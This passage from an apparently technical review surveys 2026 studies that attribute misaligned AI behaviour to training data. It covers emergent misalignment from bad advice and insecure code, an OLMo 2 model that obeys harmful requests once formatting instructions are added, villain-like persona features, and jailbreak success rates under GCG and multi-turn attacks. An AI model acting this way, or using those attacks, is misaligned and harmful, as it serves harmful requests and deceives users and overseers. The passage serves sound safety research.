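These results are averages over 12 runs, so they concern the average effect of removing a group. They support using the scores to decide which advice to remove first, but do not show that the scores can predict how many points the misalignment rate will fall. Part of the difference comes from how well the model learns to give bad career advice. Training on only the least influential fifth lowered misalignment on that narrow task from about 95% to just under 80%.

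Another experiment shows that finding harmful examples is different from estimating their effects. Half of the training data was good advice, and WildGuard separated it from the other half with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC. But removing the examples WildGuard chose did not change misalignment any more than removing the ones EK-FAC chose.

In ten further models from the Qwen and Llama families, removing the most influential examples always left less misalignment than removing the least influential ones. But the scores depended on the model, and filtering one model's data with scores computed on another usually had a smaller effect. Scores from different seeds of the same model had rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Between models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars, and some were negative for career and educational advice.

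Paulo and colleagues could not determine what makes an example influential. Advice that was clearly wrong or overconfident tended to have higher influence scores, but selecting examples by those properties changed misalignment less than selecting them by influence.

### Influence on a trait instead of an answer

A surrogate based on sample answers depends on every word in them, including words that have nothing to do with the behaviour. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace it with a direction in the model's activations. If a(x) is the list of activations at one layer for a test input x, and v is a direction associated with a trait such as "evil", the surrogate is v · a(x). Apart from sign and scale, the score of a training example z is then

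∇(v · a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z),

which is the influence-function formula with a new measured behaviour.

Ordinary influence scores mostly identified generic concepts. For a violent answer about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and free-speech law, the ordinary scores identified training data about legal terms, tax relief and food, while the new scores identified data about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

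They also derive two faster scores by simplifying the formula:

1. Replace H⁻¹ with the identity matrix, and ignore how the shared parameters connect the test input to the training example. This leaves v · ∇_a ℓ(z), where ∇_a is the gradient with respect to the activations.
2. Approximate that gradient by the difference between the activations for the training answer and those for the model's own answer to the same prompt. This gives a score called projection difference.
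3. Leave out the model's own answer. This gives v · a(z), the projection on a probe direction described earlier.

The final score is an association score because it does not account for how training on z would change the model. Computing it for 1,000 examples took 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 seconds for the full method, which also requires computing the inverse Hessian beforehand.

To compare the methods, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in mathematics. They removed the examples with the highest or lowest scores, fine-tuned again, and had a language model rate the answers from 0 to 100 for evil or sycophancy. Removing the highest-scoring examples lowered the rating in every setting, and the full method gave the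 best results. The faster scores were competitive when the training data resembled the test questions, but unreliable for the mathematical mistakes, where simple projection sometimes failed completely.

In the most striking result, a model trained on the whole insecure-code dataset had an evil rating of only about 1, while training on just the most influential examples produced a rating roughly ten times higher. A developer who tested only the first model might conclude that the data was nearly harmless.

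It is less clear how much of the tenfold increase comes from ranking the insecure examples correctly. Half of the full dataset was secure code, so a method that only excluded this half would also raise the proportion of harmful data. Comparing the selected group with an equally large random sample of insecure examples would separate the two explanations. The rating is also an average severity rather than the share of answers that were evil, so a rating of 10 could mean that a few answers were very evil or that many were slightly evil.

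Kowal and colleagues then tried the methods on OpenAssistant, a dataset of human-written conversations, using a Qwen2 model with 7 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on all the English conversations raised the evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3 and the instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Simple projection gave the best result. Training on the 5% of conversations it ranked safest gave an evil rating of 0.8 and the same instruction-following score. An association score can therefore be a useful filter even though it does not estimate an effect.

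### A harmful behaviour that nobody planted

The misaligned datasets above are artificial, but Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* investigates a behaviour that arose by accident in the training of OLMo 2. The 7-billion-parameter model normally refused harmful requests. After a later stage called preference training, it complied with many of them if they included a formatting instruction. One such request was for false information about a competitor in no more than 50 words. The model still refused when the formatting instruction was removed.

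This stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each training example is a prompt with an accepted answer and a rejected one, and training makes the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Other language models wrote the answers in advance, so removing a pair leaves the remaining data unchanged, unlike in reinforcement learning.

Goodfire scored the pairs in three steps:

1. Collect 150 harmful requests with formatting instructions that the model refused before preference training and fulfilled after it. For each, subtract the activations for the refusal from those for the harmful answer, and average the differences into one direction.
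2. For each training pair, subtract the activations for the rejected answer from those for the accepted one.
3. Rank the pairs by the cosine similarity between their difference and the average direction.

All activations came from the model before preference training. In the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted answer fulfilled an objectionable request and the rejected answer refused it. For example, one accepted answer was a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. The lowest-ranked pairs mostly showed the reverse.

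The ranking shows only an association, so Goodfire changed the data and repeated the preference training from the same checkpoint. They measured the harmful behaviour on 120 separate requests from real users, with 100 answers to each.

| Change to the 378,000 training pairs | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
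| Remove all data from the four worst of 20 source models | 84% |

Removing 30,000 pairs chosen by this ranking worked better than removing pairs chosen at random, by a language-model judge or by a gradient method. For the smallest removals, the judge and the gradient method worked better than the ranking. Removal did not lower performance on tests of mathematics, instruction following or needless refusal, but swapping labels slightly lowered mathematics performance.

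The results show that the 30,000 pairs together caused much of the behaviour, but not how much any one pair contributed. They also show why the effect of removal cannot simply be extrapolated to a different change, such as swapping the two answers in each pair. At the start of DPO, swapping exactly reverses a pair's gradient, as a data weight of −1 would. This changes the weight by twice as much as removal does, so if the behaviour responded linearly, swapping would reduce it by 126%, which is impossible. When tested, swapping reduced it by 78%.

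### Data that changes when an ability appears

The measured behaviour can also be the activity of one part of the model. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) studies induction heads, which help language models continue patterns. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head makes "B" more likely to come next.

Their surrogate measured how well a head performs this function, and they calculated influence using only the head's own parameters. They used EK-FAC to score the training sequences from the period when induction heads form in four Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. They then repeated that period of training with the original data order and seeds, but either masked the gradients of the highest-scoring sequences (at most 10% of the data) or inserted extra copies of them.

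Masking delayed the heads' formation and duplication sped it up, but the models eventually reached similar head scores with or without these changes. The same changes to random sequences had almost no effect. Even after Chen and colleagues masked a random 95% of the sequences, the heads still developed to some extent. Many of the highest-scoring sequences were highly repetitive, such as computer code, lists of numbers and XML documents.

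The selected data therefore affects when the heads form more than whether they form. Measuring f(w) − f(1) only at the end of training might show almost no effect, even though the difference was large midway through.

Chen and colleagues also found that changing the data affected how well the models learned from examples in a prompt, and that this ability rose and fell with the strength of the induction heads. They interpret this as causal evidence that the heads support the ability. The experiment establishes that the data affects both, but repetitive data might be a common cause that improves each separately. To test whether the heads support the ability, researchers would have to change the heads directly while leaving the data alone.

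### Rewriting answers instead of removing examples

All the successful removals so far targeted large groups of examples or data closely tied to the behaviour. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) obtained much weaker results when they applied influence functions to a small part of a general fine-tuning dataset. They studied abstention, in which a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer, such as when AI will take over the world.

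Their surrogate was the average log-probability of abstaining answers to 300 held-out questions. They used EK-FAC to find the 2.5% of training examples with the most positive scores, which they called helpful, and the 2.5% with the most negative scores, which they called harmful. These labels only describe the predicted effect on abstention. For each group, they tried several changes:

- deleting the examples
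- doubling their weight
- replacing their answers with abstentions
- replacing their answers with attempts to answer the question

They retrained each model from the same base with the same data order, and made the same changes to random groups of equal size. The four models were OLMo 2 (1 billion and 7 billion parameters), Qwen3.5 (2 billion) and Gemma 3 (4 billion).

Deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction. Tests with other weights showed no steady relationship between weight and effect. Rewriting the answers worked much better. Rewriting them as abstentions made all four models abstain more often on unanswerable questions, and the opposite rewriting made them abstain less. Both effects were larger than those of rewriting random examples.

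Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern for refusal of harmful requests in the larger OLMo 2 model. The table gives the model's safety scores on two sets of harmful prompts, WildJailbreak and HarmBench, where higher scores are better.

| Change | Examples changed | WildJailbreak | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.792 | 0.841 |
| Double weight | Helpful | 0.779 | 0.816 |
| Double weight | Random | 0.793 | 0.853 |
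| Delete | Helpful | 0.784 | 0.825 |
| Delete | Random | 0.763 | 0.806 |
| Rewrite to refuse | Helpful | 0.880 | 0.859 |
| Rewrite to refuse | Random | 0.795 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to comply | Helpful | 0.334 | 0.416 |
| Rewrite to comply | Random | 0.346 | 0.631 |

Giving the helpful examples more weight should have raised both scores but lowered them. Deleting the helpful examples lowered the scores, as predicted, but deleting random examples lowered the scores further. Rewriting examples had much larger effects, especially when the researchers rewrote them to comply, although on WildJailbreak it hardly mattered which examples they rewrote this way. Rewriting the helpful examples to refuse also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Its score on XSTest, which measures needless refusal, fell from 0.516 to 0.252.

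#### Why successful rewriting does not confirm the scores

Rewriting an example removes its old answer and adds a new one. Let s(old) be the effect of including the example with its original answer, and s(new) the effect of including it with the rewritten answer. If the effects add up, rewriting changes the behaviour by

s(new) − s(old).

The influence score estimates s(old). Suppose the score is +0.1 for some example and s(new) is +2. If the score is accurate, rewriting the example changes the behaviour by 1.9. If the score has the wrong sign and s(old) is really −0.1, the change is 2.1. The experiment succeeds in both cases, so it does not show whether the score has the right sign. Doubling the example's weight would show this, because the behaviour would change by +0.1 or −0.1, but the doubling experiments gave inconsistent results.

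Comparing the selected examples with random ones does show that the ranking finds good examples to rewrite, probably because it finds prompts related to the target behaviour. Luo and colleagues measured how strongly each example activated a direction associated with unanswerable questions, and found that both the helpful and the harmful examples scored well above the dataset average. Training a model to abstain on such a prompt probably generalises to similar questions more easily than training it to abstain on a request for a recipe.

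Selecting examples by this direction alone worked about as well as selecting them by influence for making models abstain less, but much less well for making them abstain more, perhaps because many of the selected examples already had abstaining answers. Influence functions therefore captured more than topical similarity, at least for rewriting meant to increase abstention.

The weak results for deletion do not necessarily contradict those of Paulo and colleagues. Paulo and colleagues removed 20% of a dataset in which every example was bad advice, while Luo and colleagues removed 2.5% of a general dataset in which many other examples could have similar effects. The true effect of such a small removal may be close to zero and hard to distinguish from training noise. Whatever the explanation, deleting the top 2.5% was not an effective way to change abstention.

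### Web documents that activate a harmful persona

Misalignment might also draw on a persona the model learned in pre-training, such as a villain's way of talking. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for documents that could have produced such a persona. They first used a sparse autoencoder to find features, which are directions in a model's activations. They identified features that became more active after misaligned fine-tuning than after harmless fine-tuning, and selected those related to jailbreaks, deception, mockery and similar themes.

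The researchers tested whether a feature affects behaviour by adding its direction to the activations of a well-behaved model while the model answered questions. About 20% of the selected features caused misaligned answers. The strongest, in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, produced them 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after misaligned fine-tuning. Randomly chosen features almost never had this effect, so the experiment provides good causal evidence that some of the selected features control the behaviour.

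The evidence about training data is weaker. Vetter and colleagues ranked one million web documents by how strongly they activated each feature. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains and accounts of domination and abuse. This ranking measures association. The models' pre-training data is also not public, so nobody knows whether the models trained on these documents.

Vetter and colleagues then selected 1,000 of the documents for each of three features, turned them into pairs of prompts and answers that kept the original content and tone, and fine-tuned models on the pairs. The highest misalignment rate was 4.58%, in a Gemma 3 model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. Fine-tuning on the unedited documents worked even less well.

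They also had a language model write new prompts and answers, using each document only as a source of ideas. Training on these pairs raised misalignment in Gemma 3 to 10.42%, with fewer than 10% of answers incoherent. Pairs based on random web documents gave 3.96%, so the topic contributed to the effect. Across models and learning rates, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times as high after training on pairs based on the selected documents as after training on pairs based on random ones.

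Relevant content was therefore not enough to cause misalignment in these experiments, and its form also mattered. The model-written pairs resemble an assistant answering a user and may also have stylistic features typical of language models. Vetter and colleagues could not tell which mattered more. Testing similar pairs written by people would be one way to find out.

None of these experiments estimates the effect of removing the web documents from pre-training. Fine-tuning adds text to a finished instruction-following model, whereas in pre-training the model would train on the same text much earlier, among trillions of other tokens. A document could help create a villainous persona during pre-training but fail to activate it in later fine-tuning.

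### Gradient similarity with and without retraining

*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reports two results that use the same score but are supported by different kinds of evidence. The score compares the gradient of a training example with the gradients of harmful answers, using only the last four blocks of layers to save compute. It does not correct for curvature.

The experiment on emergent misalignment used a Qwen and a Mistral model that others had fine-tuned on insecure code. It collected the models' misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming, then scored 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 matched examples of secure code. A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time for the Mistral model and 60.4% of the time for the Qwen model, compared with 50% for guessing.

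There was no new training, so this is evidence of association only. The gradients of insecure code resemble those of harmful answers, although the texts have little in common. But the models had trained on the insecure examples and not on the secure ones, which might explain part of the difference between the two sets' gradients. Betley and colleagues had already shown experimentally that the insecure dataset causes misalignment, but the scores do not show which of its examples are responsible.

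Reddy and colleagues also studied Tulu 3, a general fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples. They removed the 20% whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers and trained four models on the rest, with three random seeds each. For comparison, they instead removed either random examples or the examples that a language-model judge rated least safe. They then attacked the models with GCG, which searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request.

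| Model | Full dataset | Random 20% removed | Judge's 20% removed | Gradient-selected 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 1.7 billion parameters | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

The numbers are the shares of attacks that succeeded. Removing the gradient-selected data made every model harder to attack. The largest model's rate fell by 4.7 points, but removing a random 20% of the data lowered it by 2 points, so the selection accounts for the other 2.7. A different attack, which builds up to a harmful request over several turns, also succeeded less often, but the improvements were smaller.

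These experiments support the claim that training on the selected group makes models easier to attack, but they do not show that each removed example did harm. The group included about 40% of two subsets of safety training data, and some of the removed examples were short refusals of harmful requests. It also had relatively many coding examples with error messages and mathematics problems told as stories. Reddy and colleagues treat these patterns only as suggestions, and propose removing a single type, such as examples with error messages, to see whether the attack rate falls.

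All the scores came from one Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, yet the filter also worked on larger models and models from other families. Paulo and colleagues, by contrast, found that scores lose accuracy when applied to another model. A group of nearly 190,000 examples may transfer more reliably than a detailed ranking of a few thousand similar ones.

### Unlearning as a partial test

When retraining takes too much compute, researchers sometimes use unlearning instead, which is further training that makes a finished model worse on selected text. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, used it to check where social reasoning comes from. They divided a pre-training corpus into groups of documents, some of them by topic, and used the gradient method TrackStar to estimate how each group affects benchmark answers. The benchmarks included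 SocialIQA, which asks about everyday social situations, and science tests.

The scores linked social and scientific reasoning to different parts of the corpus. Literature, for example, had high scores for SocialIQA. Unlearning material from high-scoring topics lowered performance on the matching benchmark more than unlearning random documents within the topic, so the damage is less likely to have come merely from disrupting a broad subject. Similar tests on two other models with public training data also showed selective damage, although different topics mattered.

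Matlin and colleagues accurately describe this as partial causal validation. Unlearning is a real intervention, but it acts on the finished model rather than on the training data. In the example with ten copies of one fact, removing one copy before training changes nothing, but unlearning that copy may suppress the fact altogether because all ten contain the same words. This result would show that the model relies on the fact, but it would not estimate f(w) − f(1) for the document.

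### Traits that the data does not display

Attribution is especially difficult when the training data shows no sign of the trait it causes. Vetter and colleagues cite research by Alex Cloud and colleagues in which one model passed behavioural traits to another through data that seemed unrelated to those traits. The post *open distillation of hereditary traits 1* outlines a simple way to study this, in which researchers train a student model on answers from a teacher with a known trait, such as Gemma 3's tendency to express negative emotions. They can vary the prompts and whether the student has had any training beyond pre-training.

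Text retrieval would not help if the teacher's answers never mention or display the trait. Gradient scores might find a connection, but even perfect scores could be of little use. Suppose 10,000 answers each raise the rate of a trait in the student by 0.002 percentage points, and the effects add up to 20 points. Removing any 1,000 of them lowers the rate by 2 points, so no ranking can do better than random removal.

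A better test in this case is to replace the source of the data. Researchers could keep the prompts, have a teacher without the trait write the answers, and train a second student. The difference between the students would show the effect of changing teachers, which could also reflect differences between the teachers other than the trait. Goodfire similarly targeted the source when it removed four source models, which reduced the harmful behaviour more than removing the highest-ranked pairs did.

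### The designs compared

All the tests with new training changed groups of examples, so none of them measures the effect of a single document.

| Study | Score | Change to the data | New training | Main control | Supported claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | Influence on the contrast between good and bad answers | Remove 20% of bad advice | Fine-tuning, 12 runs per removal | Random removal | The ranking predicts which groups contribute more, on average |
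| Kowal and colleagues | Influence on a trait direction | Remove or keep the highest-scoring examples | Fine-tuning | Other scores and the lowest-scoring examples | The ranking finds groups with strong effects on the trait |
| Goodfire | Similarity of activation differences | Remove or swap 30,000 pairs | Preference training | Random removal | The selected pairs together cause much of the behaviour |
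| Chen and colleagues | Influence on an induction head | Mask or duplicate up to 10% of sequences | Part of pre-training | The same changes to random sequences | The selected data changes when the heads form |
| Luo and colleagues | Influence on abstaining or refusing answers | Delete, reweight or rewrite 2.5% | Fine-tuning | The same changes to random examples | The ranking finds good examples to rewrite, but its reweighting predictions fail |
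| Vetter and colleagues | Activation of a persona feature | Add web documents or pairs based on them | Further fine-tuning | Random documents | The content contributes to misalignment when a model rewrites it as answers |
| Reddy and colleagues, insecure code | Gradient similarity | None | None | Matched secure code | The code and the harmful answers have similar gradients |
| Reddy and colleagues, Tulu 3 | Gradient similarity | Remove 20% | Fine-tuning, three seeds | Random removal | The selected group makes models easier to attack |
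| Matlin and colleagues | TrackStar, added up over groups | Unlearn selected documents | Further training of the finished model | Random documents within the topic | The finished model's ability depends on the selected material |
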